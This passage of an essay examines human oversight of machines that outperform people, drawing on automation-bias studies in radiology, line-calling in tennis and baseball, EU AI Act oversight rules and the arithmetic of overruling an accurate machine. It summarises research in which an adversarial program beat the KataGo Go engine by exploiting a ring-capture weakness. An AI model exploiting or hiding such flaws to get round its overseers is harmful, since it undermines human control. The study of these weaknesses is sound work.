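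Effort falls less when the worker has the final say, because a project the worker finds always goes ahead. This may be a reason to leave a person in charge even when the machine would choose better. The worker still has less reason to search if the machine's choice would suit them nearly as well.

A better machine always benefits the organisation if the worker's aims differ enough from the organisation's, or if the worker's effort hardly depends on the machine's quality. Otherwise, the organisation may prefer a machine that fails more often. It could even choose one whose recommendations the worker dislikes, so that the worker searches harder for an alternative. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, gives the example of hiring managers who prefer people like themselves. An unbiased program might prompt them to read every application just to build a case for the candidate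 they already wanted, which is not the kind of extra effort an employer wants.

The example with α = 0.8 assumes that a worker with no machine tries hard enough to succeed every time, much as Dell'Acqua assumes that checks are always right. But his recruiters were right only 72 percent of the time on their own, so withholding a good machine from them would have done little to protect accuracy. A hospital taking this approach would have to let software miss tumours it could have found, in the hope that radiologists would find more of them. The Swedish screening trial does not support this, since radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it.

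An organisation could instead keep the good machine and change what people are paid for. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that even someone who is more accurate than the machine may sensibly accept its answer. If a right answer earns £1, and a person is right 90 percent of the time and the machine 85 percent, solving the problem alone earns the person only 5 pence more on average, so anyone who values the saved effort at more than that will accept the machine's answer. The paper proposes a bonus for decisions people make independently, though this would also reward them for overruling a machine that was right.

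### Looking without finding

People can look over every part of a piece of work and still miss things when someone else has already checked it. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to find cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Each picture was blurry except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the board each student examined.

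About half of the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks around the defects it had found. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 pictures, then missed five in the last 80. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while those working alone found 4.2.

The two groups did not clearly differ in how long they searched or how much of each board they uncovered (around 90 percent). They also rated their own effort similarly high. Cymek and colleagues think that students in the robot group looked at the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an employer who recorded only inspection time would miss the problem.

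Lost practice could also explain the result. Students working alone had spent three quarters of the session finding defects themselves, while the robot had found them all for the other group. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests, because that figure appears to come from a test for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.07.

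People can also become careless when the first inspector is human. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which people made less effort with a very reliable partner but not with a moderately reliable one, and sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor one. Similarly, Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent the most time on each application when they were given the weakest machine.

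Radiologists' mistakes with AI can be much larger in experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. For each scan, they saw a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table comes from *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reviews the study.

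| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. But this drop is measured against their accuracy with correct suggestions, so it includes any benefit from those as well as the harm from wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of software in real use, and no patient depended on the answers.

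Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans rated as clearly normal fell from 63 to 23 percent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 percent among very experienced ones. The study had only 30 such readings at each level of experience, but the result fits the idea that people who can judge a scan themselves are harder to mislead.

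Even people who judge a scan correctly sometimes follow an AI's wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainees in breast imaging classified scans and recommended what to do next. In 19.4 percent of the cases they classified correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI. People defer to human experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

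### When the machine gives no warning

A machine can also mislead people when it gives no warning, since they may take that as a sign that all is well. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, of the cancers the AI had missed, the typical reader found 71 percent when working alone and 39 percent when working with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the software had not marked them.

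Unlike the experiment with suggested ratings, this study compares AI with no AI, so it is better evidence of harm. But the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often the harm would occur in practice. In the Swedish trial, which used ordinary patients, any harm of this kind was smaller than the benefit.

Wimbledon had a similar problem in July 2025, at its first tournament without human line judges. Cameras tracked every shot, and an automated system called the balls that landed out. *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025) reports that someone accidentally switched the system off during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. It stayed off for three points before anyone noticed. On one of those points, Kartal hit a shot that clearly landed out, and the system didn't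 call it.

The umpire, Nico Helwerth, could have called the ball out himself. Instead he stopped play and had the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova had been one point from winning the game but lost it, though she won the match. She said Helwerth told her afterwards that he thought the ball had been out. If he did, he had the right answer and didn't use it, like the trainees who classified a scan correctly and then followed the AI.

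The club's chief executive insisted that the system was not AI and suggested that Helwerth hadn't seen the ball properly. She also said that two other officials should have told him the system was down. So three people could have caught the failure, and none did in time. The failure was hard to notice partly because a line-calling system is also silent whenever a ball is in. The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the ball tracking by hand. That prevents the same accident, but it wouldn't help officials notice a different failure.

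### Overruling good advice

People often ignore advice that would have helped them, though over-reliance gets more attention. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI predictions for the scans they were reading. The radiologists took longer with the predictions than without them and were, on average, no more accurate.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) attributes this mainly to two mistakes. The radiologists were overconfident in their own judgement, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same scan. If a radiologist and the software both identify pneumonia from the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent signs would be. A radiologist can therefore trust the software too little when it disagrees with her and too much when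 it agrees.

Studies outside radiology have found similar problems. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) reports that Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, also got disappointing results when he gave AI to fact-checkers. Almog cites a study of bail decisions in which 90 percent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it.

Doctors can also gain little from a good machine when the task is open-ended. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The typical score was 76 percent for doctors with access and 74 percent for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't measure why access helped so little, but the doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

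People may also reject advice because of how accepting it would make them look. Almog tested this with 220 Americans, who sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each answer, they saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the system was right 85 percent of the time. They earned a $5 bonus if their final answer was right in one randomly chosen round.

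At the end, everyone had a short video call with the researcher to find out whether they had won. Half learned in advance that he would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The review did not affect their pay, and they had no reason to expect to meet him again.

People who expected the review switched to the AI's answer in 39.5 percent of rounds, compared with 44 percent for the others. Their final answers were right 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent for the others. So they gave about three fewer right answers for every five recommendations they turned down because of the review. They spent no more time deciding, which suggests that they weren't checking the advice more carefully.

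More of them said they felt uncomfortable about the call (42, compared with 27 in the other group), which supports the idea that they cared what the researcher would think. But they may also have taken the review as a hint that they weren't supposed to use the AI much. The effect came almost entirely from non-white participants. Almog treats this as exploratory, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

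The participants who expected no review also rejected too much good advice, since they would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always accepted it. Those who expected a review rejected even more because they worried about their image. People have more reason to worry about this at work, where colleagues and managers may think that someone who always agrees with a machine isn't needed.

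### What determines which mistake people make

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Experiments built around wrong advice, such as the mammogram experiments, are designed to find over-reliance. A study that averages over all cases counts both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, and when the machine is usually right, people have many more chances to make the second mistake.

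The same person can accept some of a machine's wrong answers and reject some of its right ones. Suppose a machine is right in 85 of 100 cases, and the person checking it accepts 8 of its 15 wrong answers and replaces 15 of its right answers with wrong ones. If the person corrects the other 7 errors, the final score is 77, which is worse than the machine's 85. A manager who sees only the 8 missed errors might tell this person to question the machine more often, which could easily lower the score further.

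The timing of advice probably matters. Almog's participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, while the radiologists who followed wrong ratings saw them along with the scans. Almog cites an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023), in which people were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice if they received it before forming their own opinion. Asking people to answer first may therefore protect them from bad advice but also lead them to ignore some good advice.

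How easily people can check an answer also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a doctor can quickly inspect, such as a possible polyp. Checking a whole diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who is less accurate than the machine may have no good way to tell when it is wrong. The review presents this as a hypothesis, which would explain why AI helped in colonoscopy and breast screening but not in the trial with written cases. Checking is harder where the machine has marked nothing, because the doctor has to search the whole image for anything it missed.

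People are better placed to check a machine when they know something it doesn't. Almog describes a study by Grimon and Mills (2025) of child protection workers who decided which reported families to investigate. The algorithm used only the family's background, while the workers could also read the details of the report, and their training explained this difference. The workers made better decisions when they had the algorithm's advice. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had no such advantage, since he had told them to judge only mathematical ability, from a few facts on a screen.

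Knowing that a machine is better has mixed effects on these two mistakes. The recruiters followed their machine more often the more accurate they believed it to be, which makes them less likely to override a correct answer but more likely to accept a wrong one. A radiology trainee who knows that the software outperforms her might accept one unmarked scan too quickly, then reject a correct mark on another because her supervisor is watching. To find out which mistake does more harm, her hospital would have to record her opinion before and after she sees the software's, and compare both with the eventual diagnosis.

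## Being checked by a machine that is usually right

Tennis umpires seem to have become more careful on many shots after players gained the right to have cameras review close calls, and to have started avoiding the mistake that embarrassed them most. They did so even though people checked by a better machine have an obvious reason to relax, because the machine will catch their mistakes. People who think the machine is a poor judge may respond quite differently.

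### Tennis umpires after Hawk-Eye

Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to work out where a tennis ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. In March 2006 a tournament on the top men's tour let players use it to challenge umpires' calls, and many others soon followed. Players get two or three challenges per set and keep any that succeed. A large screen shows the result to the whole stadium.

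*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) compares 109 matches played before tournaments allowed challenges with 589 played afterwards. The cameras were already recording for television in the earlier matches, so the researchers could count mistakes in both periods. For the later matches, they used records of challenges to recover the umpires' original calls. A match has up to ten umpires, and the data don't show who made which call, so the results describe the whole team.

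Before players could challenge calls, umpires were wrong about 13.9 percent of balls that landed within 100 millimetres of the line. Afterwards, this error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 8 percent. The fall is not statistically significant once the researchers adjust for differences between the shots, such as speed and distance from the line. The evidence of improvement is stronger for shots other than serves, where the error rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, or 17 percent.

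Umpires called more balls in, so their mistakes on balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out rose by 8.5 percentage points, or 34 percent. Mistakes on balls up to 20 millimetres inside the line fell by 4.1 points. About half of these very close balls were in, so umpires made roughly two extra wrong "in" calls for each wrong "out" call they avoided. Mistakes fell more, by 7.7 points, on balls 20 to 40 millimetres inside the line.

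Almog and colleagues think umpires favoured "in" because a wrong "out" call had become more awkward. If a player successfully challenges an "in" call, that player wins the point, which is the correct result. A wrong "out" call stops a point that should have continued, and the players cannot resume it from the same position. The umpire must then decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either replay the point or award it to the challenger. Either decision may infuriate one of the players in front of the crowd.

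### How much umpires disliked being overruled

To estimate how strong this dislike is, Almog and colleagues model an umpire who finds close attention tiring. The umpire chooses how closely to watch and how sure to be before calling a ball out. Watching more closely reduces both wrong "out" calls and wrong "in" calls. Requiring more certainty before calling "out" reduces wrong "out" calls but adds wrong "in" calls.

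In the model, a correct call is worth 1 to the umpire and an uncorrected mistake is worth 0. The researchers use umpires' accuracy before challenges began to estimate how tiring attention is. They assume attention stayed equally tiring afterward, and then work out what an overturned call must be worth to the umpire to explain the new pattern of mistakes. An umpire who cared only about reaching the right result would also value an overturned call at 1.

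| Outcome | Value to the umpire |
|---|---|
| Correct call | 1 |
| Mistake that nobody challenges | 0 |
| Wrong "in" call that Hawk-Eye overturns | 0.10 |
| Wrong "out" call that Hawk-Eye overturns | −0.37 |

An overturned "out" call was therefore worse for the umpire than a mistake that nobody corrected. The gap between a correct call and this kind of mistake grew from 1 to 1.37, so Almog and colleagues conclude that umpires cared 37 percent more about wrongly calling a ball out. But players challenged only about 45 percent of wrong "out" calls, so the average increase across all of them is about 17 percent.

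The value of an overturned "in" call is indistinguishable from zero. In the model, embarrassment therefore cancelled out almost all the relief of having the mistake corrected.

### Why umpires did not relax

These estimates suggest that umpires cared a great deal about whether they or the machine got the call right. An umpire who cared only about the right result would have had reason to relax. Umpires also couldn't rely on the machine to fix everything, because players left more than half of the umpires' mistakes unchallenged.

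Some of the results suggest that umpires watched more closely as well as favouring "in". Mistakes rose on balls that landed up to 40 millimetres out but fell on those farther out, whereas favouring "in" alone would have increased mistakes on all balls that landed out. Closer watching could also explain the difference between serves and other shots. Before a serve, umpires know when the ball is coming and roughly where it will land, so they were probably already concentrating. During a rally their attention can drift, which leaves more room for improvement.

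Umpires may also have learned from seeing their mistakes on the screen. Before challenges were introduced, they called only 42.8 percent of the closest balls in, although about 52 percent were in. Whitney and colleagues, whom Almog's team cites, found a similar bias at Wimbledon in 2007. It may arise because people see a moving object slightly ahead of its true position. Feedback could have taught umpires to correct for this, and the shift took over a year to develop fully, so learning may explain part of it. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because learning should have made the closest calls more accurate, but mistakes on serves within 20 millimetres of the line rose by 7.3 points, or 23 percent.

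Umpires might instead have worried about their careers. The men's tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess them in these years, and a senior official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. The pool of umpires also stayed much the same. But tournaments give the later rounds to better umpires, and a run of public mistakes could damage a reputation even without formal assessment. The shift towards calling balls in was clearest in the early rounds, where umpires may have more to prove.

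The study's main weakness is that it has no good comparison group. Only seven of its tournaments took place without challenges. Clay-court tournaments did not adopt challenges, but their umpires can inspect the mark the ball leaves and so have different incentives. The study also can't show whether the checker had to be a machine. Umpires might have reacted the same way to a human official with a slow-motion replay.

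Tennis still benefited, even on the shots that umpires judged less accurately than before. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) that "final decisions are way better" when players can challenge calls.

### Baseball umpires in 2026

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate, and a ball if it didn't. The batter, catcher or pitcher can challenge that call, and Defector reports that the crowd sees the result within about 15 seconds. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

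Players made 10,557 challenges in the first season, about 4.35 per game, and won 54 percent of them, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Players challenge only calls they doubt, so that rate doesn't show how often umpires were wrong overall. In 2025, umpires got 92.8 percent of calls right, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*.

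It is also hard to tell from the success rate of challenges whether umpires are improving. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), players had won 53 percent of 4,452 challenges partway through the season, almost the same share as over the whole season. But the rate might stay the same if umpires made fewer mistakes while players got better at spotting them.

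Umpires now call fewer strikes on pitches just outside the zone. FanSided (2026) reports that these wrong calls fell from 2.3 percent of all pitches in 2022 to 1.6 percent in 2025, and to 1.5 percent in the first third of 2026. It argues that umpires adjusted because they knew challenges were coming.

A change in how the league graded umpires is a more likely cause. The league had excused mistakes up to two inches outside the zone. According to FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2* (2025), a new labour agreement cut this margin to three quarters of an inch on either side of the edge. Umpires then called more balls. Their overall accuracy reached a record in 2025, but their accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 points. Like the tennis umpires, they made fewer mistakes of one kind and more of another, but the change in grading explains this more simply than embarrassment does.

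In 2025, the minor leagues used challenges but the major leagues did not yet. On pitches near the edge of the zone, minor-league umpires were right 81.6 percent of the time and major-league umpires 82.2 percent. Challenges may still have helped the minor-league umpires, since the best umpires usually work in the major leagues.

Comparing 2026 with earlier seasons won't settle the matter, because the league also redefined the strike zone. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) explains that the site now measures accuracy against the new zone but has left its older figures unchanged.

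Several baseball seasons with the same zone and the same grading could test the explanation for tennis. When a challenge succeeds in baseball, officials can usually change a ball to a strike or a strike to a ball, so neither mistake forces the umpire into an awkward decision about what would have happened next. If having to make such decisions caused the shift in tennis, challenges should make baseball umpires more careful without making them favour one call.

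People in baseball disagree about how umpires feel when a challenge succeeds. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that players won six of eight challenges to C.B. Bucknor's calls in one game on the first weekend. One manager said of the umpires that he never wanted to see anybody "get embarrassed playing this game". But Snyder (2026), in *Snyder's Soapbox*, thinks an umpire who narrowly misses a call is more likely to feel relieved when the system fixes it. Embarrassment gives an umpire a reason to concentrate, while relief may give them a reason to relax.

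Umpires may dislike attention even without a machine. According to the University of Maryland, research by Archsmith and colleagues found that umpires call pitches more accurately when more is at stake. Archsmith suggests they want to avoid the publicity that follows an important mistake.

### When people think the machine is a poor judge

Tennis umpires had little reason to doubt that Hawk-Eye was more accurate than they were, but Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, studied people who doubted the machine. They asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. They told some that a group of people would rate the message and others that an AI would. They also offered some volunteers in each condition up to a dollar depending on the rating, plus $10 if their message was among the 20 best.

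The researchers timed the unpaid volunteers' writing without telling them. Those who expected human raters spent just under five minutes on average. Expecting an AI rater reduced writing time by 11 to 14 percent, or 36 to 40 seconds, among the half of volunteers who gave food shortages a lower priority. It had no detectable effect on the other half. Across all volunteers, the reductions were smaller and not significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the finding depends on this split. But the researchers had planned the split in advance, which makes the finding more credible.

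Performance pay increased writing time overall, but the less committed volunteers still wrote for about 40 seconds less when an AI would decide their bonus. Someone who thinks the AI can't recognise a good message has little financial reason to write one.

Unpaid volunteers rated the AI's ability to identify effective messages 0.61 SD below that of human raters, but this belief seems to explain only about a quarter of the lost effort. The more committed volunteers had a similarly low opinion of the AI and still wrote for just as long, presumably because they were writing to help the food bank and not to impress the rater.

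The researchers told one group that the AI would look for sympathetic and relatable messages, as a person might. These volunteers believed that it gave more weight to emotional language, but they didn't rate it as a better judge or spend longer writing.

AI evaluation doesn't always discourage people. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 players of the video game Minecraft made a tool in three ten-minute rounds, and their pay depended on a manager's rating. An AI manager that followed rules written by people paid about 40 percent less than human managers, yet players reported feeling about as motivated and as fairly treated. A harsher AI manager paid 60 percent less, and motivation and perceived fairness fell. The study measured motivation by asking players, so they may have tried less hard without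 saying so.

### What makes people try harder

Several differences could explain why tennis umpires and fundraising volunteers responded differently. Umpires' calls have a right answer and thousands of people see their mistakes, whereas the volunteers did a subjective task in private. The tennis study also compares machine review with no review, while the fundraising experiment compares an AI rater with human ones. Respect for the machine's accuracy is another plausible reason, but no study here varied it on its own.

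People can lose respect for even an accurate machine if it holds them to a standard they consider unreasonable. Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026) describes baseball umpires who resent a "near-impossible standard". They complain more about being judged on differences too small for any person to see than about the cameras being wrong.

Caring about the outcome can also either increase or reduce effort. Volunteers who cared about the food bank had to write a good message themselves, because the AI rater could not fix a weak one. An umpire who cared only about the right result could leave more of the work to Hawk-Eye, which could correct a wrong call. Almog and colleagues cite evidence that inexperienced soccer referees treat live feedback as a safety net in this way. High stakes should therefore encourage effort most when people think the machine might miss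 their mistakes.

Embarrassment depends on who is watching. The Minecraft players reacted less strongly to an unexpected rating from the rule-based AI than to one from a person, which suggests that the tennis umpires were embarrassed mainly because the players and the crowd saw them corrected. So a machine that corrected people privately might not make them try harder.

Making corrections public may lead people to avoid the more embarrassing mistake instead of the more harmful one. Almog gave Kellogg Insight the example of a judge who decides which defendants to release before trial. If an algorithm could overrule the judge for releasing someone dangerous, the judge might keep more people in jail, including some who posed no danger.

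## What a less able overseer can contribute

In tennis, the more accurate machine's decision is final, but many governments and AI companies want people to be able to overrule machines that may be more accurate than they are. These overseers have a reason to try only if their effort can improve the result. Sometimes it can, but to improve on a very good machine, they have to overrule it far more selectively than people usually have in experiments.

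### What laws and companies ask of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must help overseers understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires an overseer to be as good at the task as the machine.

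The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the obligations that the European Commission proposed to delay, and lawmakers agreed to a delay in 2026. Obligations for listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Rules for AI built into regulated products begin on 2 August 2028.

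Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the only standard for high-risk systems to have appeared by then covers quality management. Companies therefore still lack an official standard for what makes oversight effective.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants other countries to agree on four principles, the first of which is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to notice when it fails and intervene (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The statement does not explain how people could notice failures in a system more capable than they are.

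Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, places the duties on the machine. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company's models must accept correction and shutdown by authorised people, show their reasoning and keep to the goals their operators set. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) adds that they must communicate in ways people can understand. Microsoft asked for public comments and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. These duties make it easier for an overseer to step in, but a machine that accepts every correction will also accept mistaken ones.

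### Overruling a machine that is right 98 percent of the time

Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 98 percent right. An overseer who answers the same questions alone gets 85 percent right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the answers divide up like this:

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 833 | 147 |
| Machine wrong | 17 | 3 |

The overseer and the machine disagree on 164 questions, and the machine is right on 147 of those. If she overrules it every time they disagree, she corrects 17 mistakes but introduces 147 new ones. Accuracy falls from 98 to 85 percent, which is what she would have scored without the machine.

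Let *h* be the share of the machine's wrong answers that she corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Her interventions raise accuracy only if

0.02*h* > 0.98*f*, or *h*/*f* > 49.

She must be 49 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If she overrules every disagreement, *h* is 85 percent and *f* is 15 percent, so the ratio is only 5.7. Even if she corrects half of the machine's mistakes, she must overrule no more than about 1 percent of its right answers. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled a machine 15 percent of the time after he had told them it was right in more than 99 percent of cases.

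A less able overseer can do better by overruling the machine only when she is very sure. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) uses a standard model of confidence, in which a person's evidence follows one bell curve for questions whose true answer is yes and another for those whose true answer is no. How well the person can tell the two kinds of question apart is measured by *d*, the distance between the centres of the curves divided by their spread. Someone who is right 85 percent of the time and doesn't lean towards either answer has a *d* of about 2.1.

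The table applies this model to the machine that is right 98 percent of the time. It assumes that the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, that she knows exactly how strong her evidence is, and that she overrules the machine only when it is more likely wrong than right.

| Overseer's accuracy alone | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 | Accuracy together |
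|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.0% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.8 | 98.1% |
| 85% | 4.0 | 1.7 | 98.2% |
| 90% | 8.1 | 2.5 | 98.6% |
| 95% | 13.6 | 2.3 | 99.1% |

An overseer can therefore be much worse than the machine and still improve its results. But the overseer who is right 85 percent of the time disagrees with 164 answers in 1,000 and should overrule only about 6 of them.

To choose those six well, she needs to know how far the machine outperforms her. If she thinks it is right 10 times out of 11, she will overrule about 25 answers, 16 of them wrongly, and accuracy will fall to 97.4 percent.

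The table makes generous assumptions. Few people judge their own confidence so accurately, and the questions the machine gets wrong may be hard for her too. If she would have made all 20 of the machine's mistakes herself, she would correct none of them.

Her disagreement can still be useful if she doesn't have to act on it alone. Suppose she sends all 164 disputed answers to a specialist who is right 95 percent of the time, whatever she and the machine answered. The specialist would correct about 16 mistakes and add about 7, raising accuracy to 98.9 percent. If each mistake she corrects would have done ten times as much damage as each one she adds, it would even be worthwhile for her to overrule the machine every time they disagree. She would correct 17 mistakes and add 147, but the 17 would have done as much damage as 170 of the added ones.

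### How people and machines do together

In experiments, people working with a machine usually do better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that this shortfall averaged 0.23 standard deviations.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an analysis in which human-machine pairs outperformed people alone by 0.46 SD where the people were better than the machine. Where the machine was better, as it is for someone overseeing a superior machine, the pairs did 0.54 SD worse than the machine alone.

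*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, points out that human-AI pairs lost accuracy in decision tasks but gained when they created content. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no clear overall loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023, possibly because people were learning to work with AI.

More recent evidence doesn't support that hope. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the same research, includes far more studies of generative AI. Pairs of a person and a machine beat people working alone by 0.53 SD across 1,955 results. But in the 171 results that also included the machine working alone, the pairs did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the machine, by 0.35 SD (margin of error 0.18 to 0.52).

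These averages show what people typically do with a machine's answers, which may be well below what they could do. They include many people who overruled good advice for the reasons seen among recruiters and radiologists. The comparison is also slightly biased against pairs, because it sets them against the better of two measured scores, which is more likely to have been raised by luck. The results varied greatly between studies, and about 94 percent of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

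### Where the value can come from

An overseer's overall accuracy matters less if she has information the machine lacks. Suppose 5 of the machine's 20 mistakes occur because it isn't given the letter a doctor sent with the scan. An overseer who reads the letters could correct those 5 and leave the machine's other readings unchanged, even if she is mediocre at reading scans.

Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, took calls about possible abuse or neglect and decided which cases to investigate, with the help of a computer's risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The workers had heard the callers and could look up other records, which probably helped them.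 The study is good evidence that people can sometimes tell when a machine has failed, though it doesn't show that they would have improved on its correct scores.

*Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people paired with a machine did no better than the machine alone on three difficult tasks. The study tested whether people would help most with cases unlike those the machine had learned from, since common sense still applies to them.

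A less able overseer can also add value by checking work that is easier to check than to do. Anyone who can multiply can confirm the factors of a large number, however hard they were to find. Mathematics has gone furthest in making work easy to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that the usual way of stacking oranges packs them as tightly as possible. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 percent certain the proof was right but could not check all of it. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote it in a form that a computer could verify step by step, and finished in 2014.

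A person who could never have found such a proof can still be sure that it holds. People only need to check that the theorem and its definitions express the intended claim, which takes care but much less ability than finding the proof. Few other jobs offer a comparable way to be sure. A programmer can run tests on code she couldn't have written, but tests cover only the situations someone thought of.

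A machine can be far better than people on average and still fail where a competent person would succeed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, for example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the Go engine that researchers used to grade professionals' moves. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the program.

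The attacking program let KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a ring, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. A decent human player would have noticed the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions, which protected it against the original attack. But when Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, so the underlying weakness remained as of that study.

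This result is encouraging for overseers because it shows that a much weaker player can understand and use a flaw in a much stronger one. But finding the flaw took another program and a great many games, and professionals had played against KataGo for years without noticing it. The positions that expose the flaw also seldom arise in normal play, so someone watching ordinary games would rarely have had anything to correct. People may contribute more by using other software to search for a machine's weaknesses than by waiting for it to make a mistake.

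Finally, someone has to decide what the machine should try to achieve, and a person can do this without being right more often than the machine. A program may predict better than any doctor how long a patient would live with and without an operation, but the patient decides whether a longer life is worth a painful recovery. Microsoft's consultation on its code also asked the public how an AI should treat someone in a sensitive state, and people's answers to such questions help determine what counts as good behaviour.

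Authority over goals gives people a reason to stay involved even if machines become better at every task. It may also partly explain why human-machine pairs do better at creating content than at making decisions, since the person often decides what the content is for. But this authority justifies a smaller role than many overseers have. For example, a patient's right to refuse an operation doesn't justify a hospital paying someone to reread every scan.

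### When oversight is a formality

In many jobs, an overseer may have none of these advantages. She sees only what the machine sees, checking an answer takes as much skill as producing it, she fails on the same cases it does, and someone else has already set the goal. Her best policy is to approve everything, because any effort she makes is wasted if she agrees with the machine and probably harmful if she doesn't. In the model of checking described earlier, she has no reason to investigate, and if she understands her situation, she won't try.

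*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that where the machine is already stronger and people can measure the quality of its decisions, human involvement has repeatedly made the results worse unless someone carefully designed the collaboration.

An overseer who improves the results may still improve them too little to stay motivated. The overseer who is right 85 percent of the time adds about two right answers per 1,000 questions if she judges her own confidence perfectly. At five minutes a question, she would work about 83 hours to add those two answers.

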